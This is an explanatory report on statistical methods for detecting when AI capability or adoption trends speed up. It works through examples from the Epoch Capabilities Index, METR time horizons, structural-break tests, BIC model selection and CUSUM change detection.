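# Detecting the onset of rapid change in AI capabilities and adoption

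## What does it mean for AI progress or adoption to speed up?

AI progress speeds up when the abilities of new AI systems improve at a faster rate than before. Adoption speeds up when people and firms start using those systems faster than before. Detecting either change requires a measure that covers the periods before and after it, with enough observations in each. Observations after the change are scarce at first because leading models appear only every few months, and surveys and company accounts come out at similar or longer intervals. Every figure also contains some error. A speed-up is usually clear on a chart several years later, but in the first months it appears only as two or three somewhat high points, which can also occur by chance.

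In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours of work (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but recent models had perhaps improved faster than that, though the record was ambiguous. About five weeks later METR, the nonprofit that makes these measurements, put Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at roughly 12 hours, compared with about five for the model that led when she made her forecast. METR's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been almost nothing or more than tenfold. In April, Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artifact.

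### Four shapes

Writers use "acceleration" for four different patterns. The first is a jump in level, where a single advance lifts the series, which then climbs at its old rate. The second is a steeper slope, where the rate rises at some date and stays higher. The third is a continuously bending curve, where the rate keeps rising. The fourth is ordinary exponential growth, which adds the same percentage in every period. On a chart with evenly spaced units, exponential growth looks slow for years and then seems to surge, although the percentage growth rate hasn't changed.

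Suppose an index of AI capability stood at 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 in the last five quarters, with a typical error of 2 points in each figure. The table continues it in five ways. The jump adds 3 points once. The steeper slope raises the quarterly gain from 2 points to 3. The bending curve starts with a gain of 2.5 points, which grows by half a point each quarter. The last column assumes the index was already growing by 14 percent a quarter. Its past values would then have been 11.8, 13.5, 15.4, 17.5 and 20, too close to the straight line to tell apart given the error.

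| Quarters after the onset | Old trend | Jump | Steeper slope | Bending curve | Exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 25 | 23 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| 2 | 24 | 27 | 26 | 25.5 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 26 | 29 | 29 | 29 | 29.6 |
| 4 | 28 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 33.8 |
| 8 | 36 | 39 | 44 | 54 | 57.1 |

After three quarters, all four patterns are at 29 or just above. Until then, they are never more than 2.5 points apart, which is barely more than the typical error of a single figure, and even the old trend is only 3 points away. After two years, they range from 39 to 57. They also differ in practical meaning. Exponential growth is not a new development. A jump brings later levels forward once, here by a quarter and a half. A steeper slope puts the series further ahead of the old trend every quarter, and a bending curve does so at a growing rate.

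Published data leave the same ambiguity. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results, fitted four growth curves (linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating), where "linear" means ordinary exponential growth in task length. All four matched the existing data equally well, but their forecasts differ. On the linear curve, AI reaches tasks that would take a human 125 years at some point between June 2031 and October 2033. On the quadratic curve, it does so between July 2028 and March 2032.

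In practice, a one-time jump is also hard to distinguish from a change in slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) granted that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thought the results of Anthropic's unreleased models ruled this out. Acceleration may also be gradual. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) looked for one breakpoint in a capability series and remarked that real accelerations might be more continuous.

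### Raw and logarithmic scales

Equal distances represent equal amounts on a raw scale and equal ratios on a logarithmic scale. Constant percentage growth therefore curves upward on a raw chart but forms a straight line on a logarithmic one, so the table's exponential column has the same slope throughout when plotted on a logarithmic axis.

The steeper slope looks like a lasting speed-up on a raw chart, but on a logarithmic chart it looks like a short interruption in a long slowdown. The index first rose from 12 to 20 in steps of 2 points a quarter, while its percentage growth fell from 17 to 11 percent a quarter. When the steps increased to 3 points, growth rose to 15 percent, then fell again, reaching 7 percent by the eighth quarter at the new pace.

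With real data, too, which of two gains is larger can depend on how they are measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents succeeded at the company's own research tasks between March and October 2026. The success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The two gains are about equal in percentage points (23 and 22), but the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones.

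Percentages add a further complication because they cannot exceed 100. If AI use spreads from firm to firm by a steady process, the share of firms using it typically follows an S-curve, with small gains at first, the largest gains when half the firms have adopted it, and small gains again near the end. The early part of that curve looks like accelerating adoption even if the underlying process hasn't changed. To judge whether a series has sped up, analysts therefore have to specify what steady progress would have looked like, which depends on the scale.

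### Onset, delay and false alarms

The onset of a change is the date when the process behind a data series changes, which statisticians call a change-point or breakpoint. Nobody observes this date directly, so observers compare new figures with a baseline trend, which is the earlier rate of progress carried forward, and use a rule to decide when the gap is large enough to signal a change. Detection delay is the time between the onset and the signal, and a false alarm is a signal when nothing has changed.

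An observer of the invented index might raise the alarm as soon as one figure lies more than 4 points above the old line. If the slope has risen from 2 points a quarter to 3, the true value crosses that threshold in the fifth quarter, a delay of a little over a year. If nothing has changed, random error still gives about a 17 percent chance of at least one false alarm within two years (assuming independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points and a known old line). Lowering the threshold to 2 points brings the crossing forward to the third quarter but raises the chance of a false alarm to about 75 percent. Changing the threshold only trades delay against false alarms, while smaller errors or more frequent observations reduce both.

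Using the wrong baseline can make constant percentage growth look like acceleration. With growth of 14 percent a quarter, the fourth figure should lie almost 6 points above a straight line, which assumes the same absolute increase each quarter. An observer who uses the straight line as the baseline would therefore detect a speed-up even though the growth rate had not changed.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

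A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI models. Any single one makes a poor record of pace, since benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects their results. Saturation means that the best models come close to full marks and the test no longer tells them apart. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating one score for each model jointly from many benchmarks, 41 of them in Epoch AI's overview of the index. The formula comes from Ho and colleagues:

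score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent.

The conversion matters for judging speed. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 2, and capability rises by one unit a year from two units below the benchmark's difficulty to two units above it. The yearly scores are then 2, 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. Someone who followed only this benchmark would report a sudden acceleration and then a stall, even though capability rose at a constant rate.

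Ho and colleagues estimated the three quantities from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks by finding the values that bring predicted scores closest to the actual ones. The method can compare two models even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If other models were tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how difficult one is relative to the other. These overlaps make it possible to place a model from 2020 and one from 2025 on the same scale.

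The zero and unit of the ECI scale are arbitrary. Predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of these are multiplied by a constant and the benchmark slopes are divided by it. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale of the public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A rate in points per year means nothing by itself because it depends on this choice. The slope ratio, which is the rate after a breakpoint divided by the rate before it, is the same in any unit, so analysts state accelerations in the ECI as ratios.

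The scores of record-setting models (those that scored higher at release than every earlier one) have risen roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 of the paper's original units a year, though with a possible break in 2024. The index's formula does not use release dates, so it does not assume this trend. A straight line is therefore a reasonable baseline for the index.

The index's weak point is its assumption that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and fell short on GeoBench, which tests models on images. If developers concentrate on the skills that benchmarks cover, the index can rise faster without an equal gain in other skills. Epoch AI also refits the whole statistical model when new results come in, so old scores can change slightly.

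### METR's time horizon

METR uses a similar S-curve but expresses difficulty in human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. At the short end a model picks the shell script out of four file names, which takes a person three seconds. One of the long ones, at eight hours, is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals worked on most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted

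probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the length of the task and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The remaining quantity, h, is the model's 50 percent time horizon: at t = h the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds and o3, from 2025, one of 110 minutes. Over the whole period the horizon doubled about every 207 days (95 percent interval 166 to 240). Horizons at 80 percent success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

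A two-hour horizon does not mean that a model runs for two hours, or that it can do any job a person finishes in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also vary by domain. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

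The error in a single model's estimated time horizon has historically been about a factor of two in each direction. With a doubling time of seven months, that amounts to seven months of progress either way. Errors are correlated across models because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the estimates at once, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any one point. Relying on the slope helps less with the newest models, which solve nearly everything in the suite. METR called values above 16 hours unreliable. It followed in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks in its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

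Steady progress appears as a straight line in the ECI and as exponential growth in METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues compared models that had both scores and found that the horizon is roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is again the capability score. A gain of 0.55 units a year therefore multiplies the horizon by 7.6 each year, so it doubles about every four months. Faster progress makes the ECI line steeper and the horizon's doubling time shorter.

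Equal ratios of human time may still be unequal steps in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. They fitted a flexible curve relating human time to difficulty, whereas METR had assumed that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. As successive models crossed the flat stretch, their time horizons would double rapidly and progress would appear to speed up, even if ability were improving no faster than before. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth.

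### Other series

Benchmarks measure how models perform on tests. Usage data, such as the share of firms that report using AI in surveys, track what people do with the models. AI companies' revenue measures what customers pay, so it can rise because of higher prices as well as greater use. Official statistics on productivity, investment and jobs cover the whole economy, so they reflect the effect of AI combined with every other influence.

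AI companies also keep internal measures. OpenAI reported that its median researcher's daily use of coding agents, at list prices, reached $2,400 in October 2026, up 62 percent in a month. That increase could be a one-time jump or the start of faster growth. Outsiders get such figures only when a company publishes them or gives an investigator access. METR's investigation of Anthropic found that scores on the AECI, the company's version of the ECI with different benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR published that estimate on 5 November 2026, thirteen months after the faster period began.

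## How can one tell, looking back, whether a trend has changed?

An analyst looking back at a complete series can fit one trend to all of it, or one trend up to some date and a different trend afterwards. The second description never fits worse, because it has more numbers to adjust. A test for a change in trend (a "structural break" in economics) must therefore check whether the fit improves by more than chance would produce.

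Suppose an index has these readings over twelve quarters:

12, 15, 15, 19, 20, 21, 26, 25, 28, 33, 33, 39

The straight line that best fits the readings, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared errors (SSE), gains 2.27 points a quarter. An error is the gap between a reading and the line, and the SSE here is 25.03. The last reading lies 2.7 points above the line, so someone looking at the chart might suspect that the index has sped up.

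### A date named in advance

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published a test for a date that the analyst names beforehand. Suppose a new training method came into use in quarter 9, and the analyst picked that quarter for this reason, before looking at the figures. She fits a second model made of two straight lines that meet at quarter 9. The slope is 1.99 points a quarter before that date and 3.38 after it, a slope ratio of 1.7, and the SSE falls to 15.21. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, gives the F statistic, which compares this improvement with the error that remains:

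F = [(SSE₀ − SSE₁) / k] / [SSE₁ / (n − m)]

SSE₀ is the sum of squared errors for the single line, and SSE₁ is the sum for the model with a break. The number of readings is n, the number of coefficients that may change at the break is k, and the number of coefficients in the model with a break is m. In the example only the slope changes, so k is 1 and m is 3. (Chow's test usually lets the level change too, so the two lines need not meet and k is 2.) F is 9.82 / (15.21 / 9), or 5.81. If the trend never changed and the errors are independent and normally distributed, F exceeds 5.12 only 5 percent of the time. Since 5.81 is above 5.12, the analyst can reject the single line at the 5 percent level.

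A significant result doesn't confirm the date the analyst named. Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that it may reflect a change at some other time. If the analyst had named quarter 8, F would have been 5.40, which is also significant.

### A date found by searching

More often the analyst sees a chart that seems to bend and then looks for the quarter where it bends most. The same calculation for every quarter from 3 to 10 gives:

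| Quarter of the bend | SSE | F |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.14 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 22.05 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 20.33 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 18.66 | 3.1 |
| 7 | 18.81 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 15.64 | 5.4 |
| 9 | 15.21 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 17.93 | 3.6 |

The threshold of 5.12 applies to a single F value, so it is too low for quarter 9, which was picked because its F was the largest of eight. Random errors can resemble a bend, and testing more dates makes this more likely to happen at one of them. In long series with independent errors and no break, an analyst who searched the middle 70 percent for such a bend and used the ordinary threshold would wrongly find one roughly one time in six, instead of one time in twenty.

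The economist Richard Quandt proposed using the largest value as the test statistic, and Donald Andrews later worked out how high it tends to be when nothing has changed. This is the Quandt-Andrews or sup-F test ("sup" for supremum, the largest value). According to the table in Andrews (2003), *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, the 5 percent threshold for one changing coefficient is 3.79 at a single date and 8.68 for a search over the middle 70 percent of the series. For two changing coefficients, whose effects are summed, the thresholds are 5.97 and 11.72. Searching only the middle 40 percent lowers the threshold for one coefficient to 7.47.

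The bend at quarter 9, with an F of 5.81, is therefore significant if the analyst had an independent reason to test that quarter, but not if she picked it from the table. Testing only for an increase after the same data have suggested one also overstates its significance, so *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) tested for either a faster or a slower trend.

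Andrews's thresholds are for long series, and Hansen points out that they assume explanatory variables whose average and spread stay the same over time. A trend line violates this assumption because its explanatory variable is time. When the two lines have to meet, neighbouring dates give very similar F values, so a threshold of a little over 6 is enough in long series. A series of twelve readings needs a higher one. Boldea and Hall recommend always simulating the threshold with a bootstrap. The analyst fits the model without a break, multiplies each error by a random number (either 1 or −1 is enough), adds the results back to the fitted line and records the largest F in this artificial series. After 400 or 1,000 repetitions, she sets the threshold at the value that the largest F exceeds in only 5 percent of the artificial series.

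The correction can reverse a conclusion even when the data cover a long period. Hansen tested for a break in a seven-coefficient equation for forecasting US GDP, using quarterly data from 1960 to 2011. Andrews's table gave a probability of 0.008 of getting a statistic at least that large if there were no break. A bootstrap gave a probability of 0.106, so the apparent break was no longer significant.

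### Several breaks and the uncertainty of their dates

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. For a given number of breaks, their method looks for the dates that minimize the total SSE. Trying every combination soon becomes impractical, since 200 readings allow about 1.3 million ways to place three breaks. But *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) explains that all these combinations are made up of the same stretches of data, and that there are at most 200 × 201 / 2, or 20,100, of them. A computer can calculate the error of each stretch once, then use those errors to find the best combination.

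To find the number of breaks, the analyst first tests the hypothesis of no breaks against the alternative of one or more, up to a maximum that is usually five. If the test rejects no breaks, she tests one break against two, then two against three, and stops at the first result that isn't significant. Because each further test adds a chance of a false alarm, Boldea and Hall suggest a 1 percent level for each of the five tests, which keeps the overall chance at or below 5 percent. A common shortcut is to find the most prominent break first, split the series there and search each part separately. Casini and Perron note that this works in many regressions but not for breaks in a linear trend, the case of most interest in measuring progress.

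The method usually requires each segment to contain at least 15 percent of the readings. In a twelve-quarter series, 15 percent is fewer than two readings, which is too few to determine a line. The method is better suited to long economic records, such as the US manufacturing productivity series that *The New Econometrics of Structural Change* (Hansen, 2001) uses to illustrate these tests.

The estimated date of a break is the date with the smallest SSE, and it can be far from the true one. In the simplest case, a series jumps once by δ and has independent errors with standard deviation σ. By a formula of Bai's that Hansen presents, the 95 percent confidence interval then extends about 11(σ/δ)² readings on either side of the estimate. That is about three readings each way if δ is twice σ, and eleven if they are equal. A longer history doesn't help much, because only readings near the break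 carry information about its date.

Bai's interval tends to be too narrow for small breaks. For the possible break in the GDP equation, Hansen estimated a date of late 1980, and Bai's 90 percent interval ran from spring 1979 to spring 1982. An alternative method by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller gave a thirty-year interval, from spring 1981 to spring 2011, that excludes the estimated date. For a clear break, the fall in the volatility of GDP in 1983, Bai's interval extended only one quarter either way, although the Elliott-Müller interval still covered thirteen years. In the twelve-quarter example, a rough 95 percent interval consists of every date whose SSE is not significantly higher than the lowest, and it includes all eight quarters in the table.

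### Segmented regression and BIC

Segmented regression fits straight lines joined end to end, and the analyst has to choose how many bends to allow. Ho and colleagues' search for a breakpoint in AI capability scores was of this type. The US National Cancer Institute distributes a program called Joinpoint for the same purpose, which it uses for trends in cancer statistics. One of the program's criteria is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). With k now standing for the number of bends, the National Cancer Institute's formula amounts to:

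BIC(k) = ln(SSE(k) / n) + (2k + 2) × ln(n) / n

The first term falls as the fit improves. The second is a charge for complexity. A straight line has two coefficients, its level and its slope, and each bend adds two more, its date and the change in slope. The analyst calculates the BIC for each number of bends and keeps the model with the lowest value. A stricter version, BIC3, charges three units per bend instead of two. For the twelve readings, ln(12)/12 is 0.207, and the results are:

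| Model | SSE | BIC | BIC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 25.03 | 1.149 | 1.149 |
| One bend (quarter 9) | 15.21 | 1.065 | 1.272 |
| Two bends (quarters 7 and 8) | 13.41 | 1.353 | 1.767 |

The model with one bend has the lowest BIC, but the straight line has the lowest BIC3. With twelve readings, a first bend must remove at least 34 percent of the SSE to lower BIC and at least 46 percent to lower BIC3. The bend at quarter 9 removes 39 percent.

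The National Cancer Institute's *How Joinpoint Selects the Final Model* reports that in simulations BIC did better when the changes in slope were small relative to the noise, while BIC3 did about as well as a slower permutation test when the changes were large. Since an analyst doesn't know which case applies, the program defaults to a weighted average of BIC and BIC3, with weights that depend on the data. In the example, the weighted scores with and without the bend are nearly equal, at 1.146 and 1.149.

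BIC protects less than its penalty suggests against finding a break by chance when searching many dates. In a twelve-point series, the required 34 percent reduction corresponds to an F of only 4.6, which is below the usual threshold for a date chosen in advance. A published breakpoint in a short series therefore means little if its only support is a lower BIC. Boldea and Hall favour a modified criterion in which the penalty for a break date is three times that for an ordinary coefficient.

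### Breaks near the end of the series

Sup-F tests normally don't look for breaks in the first and last 15 percent of the data, because a line fitted to only a few readings is too unreliable. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes that most research since Chow and Quandt has assumed that the break lies in the middle. If AI progress has just sped up, the break would be near the end of the data, where these tests don't look.

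Removing the restriction doesn't solve the problem, because a recent bend has had little time to move the readings away from the old line. In a series of twelve quarterly readings, a bend at quarter 10 has to be almost twice as large as one at quarter 6 to produce the same F statistic. A bend at quarter 11, with only one reading after it, has to be more than three and a half times as large as the one at quarter 6.

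Beaulieu and colleagues calculated how much the rate of global warming would have to rise for a test at the 5 percent significance level to detect the change in data from 1970 to 2024. The rate would have to rise by 84 percent if the change began in 2010, and by 133 percent if it began in 2015. With data through 2040, a 39 percent rise beginning in 2010 would be enough. In one major temperature record, the rate was about 53 percent higher after 2012 than before. This was only about half the increase needed, and they concluded that the record was too short to tell whether the rate had changed.

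Hansen describes another test by Andrews, which compares the errors in the last few readings with the errors in every earlier stretch of the same length. This too requires a long history. Ten earlier quarters contain only nine stretches of two, so the last two quarters would be the most extreme about one time in ten even if nothing had changed.

### Errors that persist

The F test in the example assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a reading that is too high has no bearing on the next one. In many series, however, errors persist, which statisticians call autocorrelation. This can produce a run of high readings, and *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem (2010)* warns that researchers easily mistake such runs for lasting shifts in level. *Changepoint Detection (2021)*, an analysis of temperatures in central England, recommends modelling shifts and autocorrelation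 together because both can produce similar runs.

The size of the problem depends on how strongly successive errors are correlated. If the correlation is 0.5, a long series contains about as much information about its trend as a series one third as long with independent errors. An F statistic that assumes independence is then about three times too large. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) found that Andrews's thresholds also perform poorly when explanatory variables are highly persistent or the size of the errors varies.

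Beaulieu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on real temperature data. When they assumed independent errors, their model placed breaks in the 1970s, 2000 and 2012, the last an acceleration. But the remaining errors were strongly correlated, so the assumption was false. Once they allowed for autocorrelation, they found no break after the 1970s in any of the four records they studied. METR's time horizons have a similar weakness, since their errors are correlated across models.

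Removing a known source of noise can make a change detectable sooner. *How robust is our accelerometer?* (Lenssen, 2026) discusses a study by Foster and Rahmstorf that subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanic eruptions and solar variation from global temperatures. Three methods found a significant acceleration in the adjusted series, although the unadjusted series still showed none. Lenssen considers the methods generally sound but objects that the tests ignored the uncertainty in the subtraction.

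### Curves without a break

All the tests so far compare the fit of one straight line with that of several. If the true path is a smooth curve, several lines will fit it better than one, so with enough data a test will indicate a break even though the rate of progress never changed abruptly.

The squares of the numbers 1 to 12 show how strong this effect is. Their increments grow by the same amount each time, so the series has no break. Yet adding one bend to a straight-line fit cuts the SSE by 92 percent, with an F of 110. A second bend reduces the SSE from 101 to 28, so BIC favours two breaks over one. The best single bend falls in the middle of the series, at the sixth or seventh number. If the series continued to 24 numbers, the best bend would move to the twelfth or thirteenth. An estimated break date that keeps moving later as data accumulate is a sign of a smooth curve rather than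 a break.

Exponential growth on a raw scale has the same effect. Taking logarithms removes it unless the growth rate itself is rising smoothly. A better check is to include a curve among the competing models. For the twelve invented readings, a quadratic curve has an SSE of 17.34, a worse fit than the model with a bend, but it has only three coefficients and its BIC of 0.989 is the lowest of all the models. An analyst who compared only straight and bent lines would have reported a change in quarter 9 that a gradual curve explains at least as well.

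### Predicting readings that the model has not used

A more flexible model always has an advantage on the data used to fit it, but loses this advantage on new readings. *Lectures on Structural Change* (Zivot, 2003) lists information about forecasting accuracy among the reasons for testing whether coefficients stay constant. An analyst can also check forecasts directly by fitting the competing models to the earlier part of a series and comparing their predictions with the later part.

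Comparing later readings with a line fitted to earlier ones is a fair check for a speed-up only if the cut-off was chosen without using those later readings, or if the readings are new. In the example, a straight line fitted to the first nine quarters underestimates the last three by 3.1, 1.1 and 5.1 points. The search selected quarter 9 because the later readings were high, so these gaps are weaker evidence of a speed-up than they appear.

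Beaulieu and colleagues withheld the temperature for 2023, the last year in their data, and predicted it from the earlier years. In all four records, the actual temperature was above the 95 percent prediction interval. This showed that 2023 was exceptional even for a warming climate, but not that the trend had become faster, since a temporary disturbance can also cause a single extreme year.

Several new readings are more informative. For quarter 16 of the invented index, the straight line predicts 45.4, the model with a bend 51.8 and the quadratic curve 51.4. With typical errors of one to two points, another year of data would probably show whether the index had left its old line, but it would not show whether the change was abrupt or gradual. Even at quarter 20, the model with a bend predicts 65.3 and the curve 67.4, a difference of only about two points.

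## How can a change be caught while the data are still arriving?

An observer following AI progress as it happens has to decide after each new reading whether to raise an alarm or keep waiting. Repeating a retrospective test after every reading has the same drawback as searching many dates, because a 5 percent test repeated indefinitely will eventually find a break in a series that has none. Sequential detection instead uses a single rule designed for continuous use.

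### Page's cumulative sum

An alarm that depends on a single reading catches big, sudden changes, but it ignores earlier readings and can miss a long run of moderately high ones. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the gaps from successive readings. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses residuals, which are the gaps between the readings and the old trend, here divided by their standard deviation. If z is the newest residual, the sum S changes as follows:

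S(new) = max(0, S(old) + z − k)

The sum starts at zero, and the observer raises the alarm when it exceeds a threshold h. The number k is called the allowance.

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) explains that a plain sum of the residuals wanders further and further from zero even if the trend holds, because the errors accumulate. Subtracting an allowance, k, from every residual pulls the sum down while nothing has changed. Resetting the sum to zero whenever it would turn negative keeps old low readings from cancelling new high ones. The best allowance is half the shift the observer wants to catch, so an allowance of 0.5 standard deviations suits a shift of one standard deviation.

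The table applies the rule to eleven invented residuals, with k = 0.5 and h = 4:

| Reading | Residual z | z − 0.5 | Sum S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 11 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

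The sum passes 4 at reading 11, although no single residual reaches 2. The sum was last zero at reading 5, so the usual estimate of the onset is reading 6.

If the errors are normally distributed, z − 0.5 is also the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability density of the residual if the average has risen by one standard deviation, divided by its density if nothing has changed. Adding logarithms multiplies the ratios, so a sum of 4.3 means that readings 6 to 11 are e^4.3, or about 74, times as probable with the shift as without it. The figure of 74 overstates the evidence, because the resets select the starting point that makes the recent readings look most unusual.

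### Average run length

Even a good rule will eventually give a false alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that the probability of a false alarm has no clear meaning when the date of the change is unknown but not random. (Bayesian rules such as Albert Shiryaev's avoid this by giving every possible date a probability.) Statisticians therefore use the average run length, the average number of readings up to the alarm. It should be long when nothing has changed and short after a change, when it is the average detection delay.

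Bourazas gives an approximation by David Siegmund:

average run length ≈ [exp(2kb) − 2kb − 1] / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166

With k = 0.5 and h = 4, b is 5.166 and exp(5.166) is 175.2, so the result is (175.2 − 5.2 − 1) / 0.5, or an average of 338 readings between false alarms. Raising h to 5 gives 938. These figures are for a chart that detects only upward changes. Textbooks usually give figures for a chart that detects changes in either direction, which produces false alarms twice as often. For that chart, the formula gives average run lengths of 169 and 469, close to the textbook values of about 170 and 465. SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, gives 465.44 for h = 5.

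The formula gives the delay after a shift if the size of the shift is subtracted from k. For a shift of one standard deviation, k becomes −0.5, and the delay is 8.3 readings with h = 4 and 10.3 with h = 5. This is as expected, because the residuals now average 1 and each reading adds an average of 0.5 to the sum. At that rate, the sum takes about eight readings to reach 4 and ten to reach 5.

A rule based on single readings would be much slower. For the same rate of one false alarm in 338 readings, it would need to raise an alarm only when a residual exceeds 2.75. It would then take 25 readings on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, instead of eight. The single-reading rule does better only for very large shifts, and Bourazas notes that many users run both rules.

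Suppose that a record-setting model appears every seven weeks and provides one reading. With h = 4, an observer then waits 58 weeks on average to catch a shift of one standard deviation and gets a false alarm every 45 years. With h = 5, the delay is 72 weeks and false alarms are 126 years apart. Such thresholds suit a factory that takes a reading every hour, where 338 readings take two weeks. An observer with seven readings a year can accept false alarms after far fewer readings. The next table takes its thresholds from Bourazas and its delays from Siegmund's formula, again with k = 0.5:

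| Average gap between false alarms | Threshold h | Average delay for a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 50 readings (6.7 years) | 2.2 | 4.8 readings (34 weeks) |
| 100 readings (13 years) | 2.8 | 6.1 readings (42 weeks) |
| 200 readings (27 years) | 3.5 | 7.4 readings (51 weeks) |
| 500 readings (67 years) | 4.4 | 9.1 readings (64 weeks) |
| 1,000 readings (134 years) | 5.1 | 10.5 readings (73 weeks) |

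Waiting times vary widely around these averages. The wait for a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, whose median is about 70 percent of its mean. If the average wait is 50 readings, half of all observers would get their first false alarm within about 35 readings, or less than five years.

### Lorden's bound

False alarms are 20 times rarer in the last row than in the first, but the delay is only about twice as long. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) attributes this to the way the sum drifts downward while nothing has changed. A false alarm requires a run of errors large enough to push the sum up to the threshold, h, despite that drift, so the average wait for one grows exponentially with h. After a real change the sum drifts upward, so the delay grows only in proportion to h.

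No other rule can escape this relationship. By a result that goes back to Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, if T is the average number of readings between false alarms and T is large, the shortest possible delay is about

ln(T) / I

where I is the information per reading, or the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio that one reading contributes after the change. (It is also known as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.) For normally distributed errors and a shift of δ standard deviations, I is δ²/2. The delay here is a worst-case average, for a change that comes at the least favourable time after the least favourable readings. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that a CUSUM with the right allowance achieves the shortest such delay for any given T.

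Lorden's formula predicts how the delay grows with T better than it predicts the delay itself. For T = 938 and a shift of one standard deviation, it gives 13.7 readings, whereas the CUSUM takes 10.3. This gap stays about the same as T increases, so it shrinks relative to the delay. The predicted growth is already accurate at this scale, since doubling T should add ln(2)/0.5, or 1.4 readings, which is the difference between the last two rows of the table.

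The size of the shift has a much larger effect on the delay. Halving the shift cuts the information in each reading to a quarter, so the delay is four times as long when false alarms are very rare. With one false alarm in 200 readings, a CUSUM designed for a shift of half a standard deviation needs about 19 readings to catch it, compared with 7.4 for a full standard deviation. At one reading every seven weeks, 19 readings take two and a half years. Halving the error shortens the delay as much as doubling the shift does, because the shift is measured in standard deviations of the error.

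### A change of slope

The delays so far assume that the average moves to its new level all at once. If a trend becomes steeper instead, the gap between the readings and the old line starts near zero and widens. Suppose the slope of the first invented index, which has an error of 2 points, rises from 2 points a quarter to 3. The index is then half a standard deviation above the old line after one quarter and two and a half after five. Information grows with the square of this gap, so the first quarter contributes 0.125 units and the fifth contributes 3.125, nearly twice as much as the first three quarters together.

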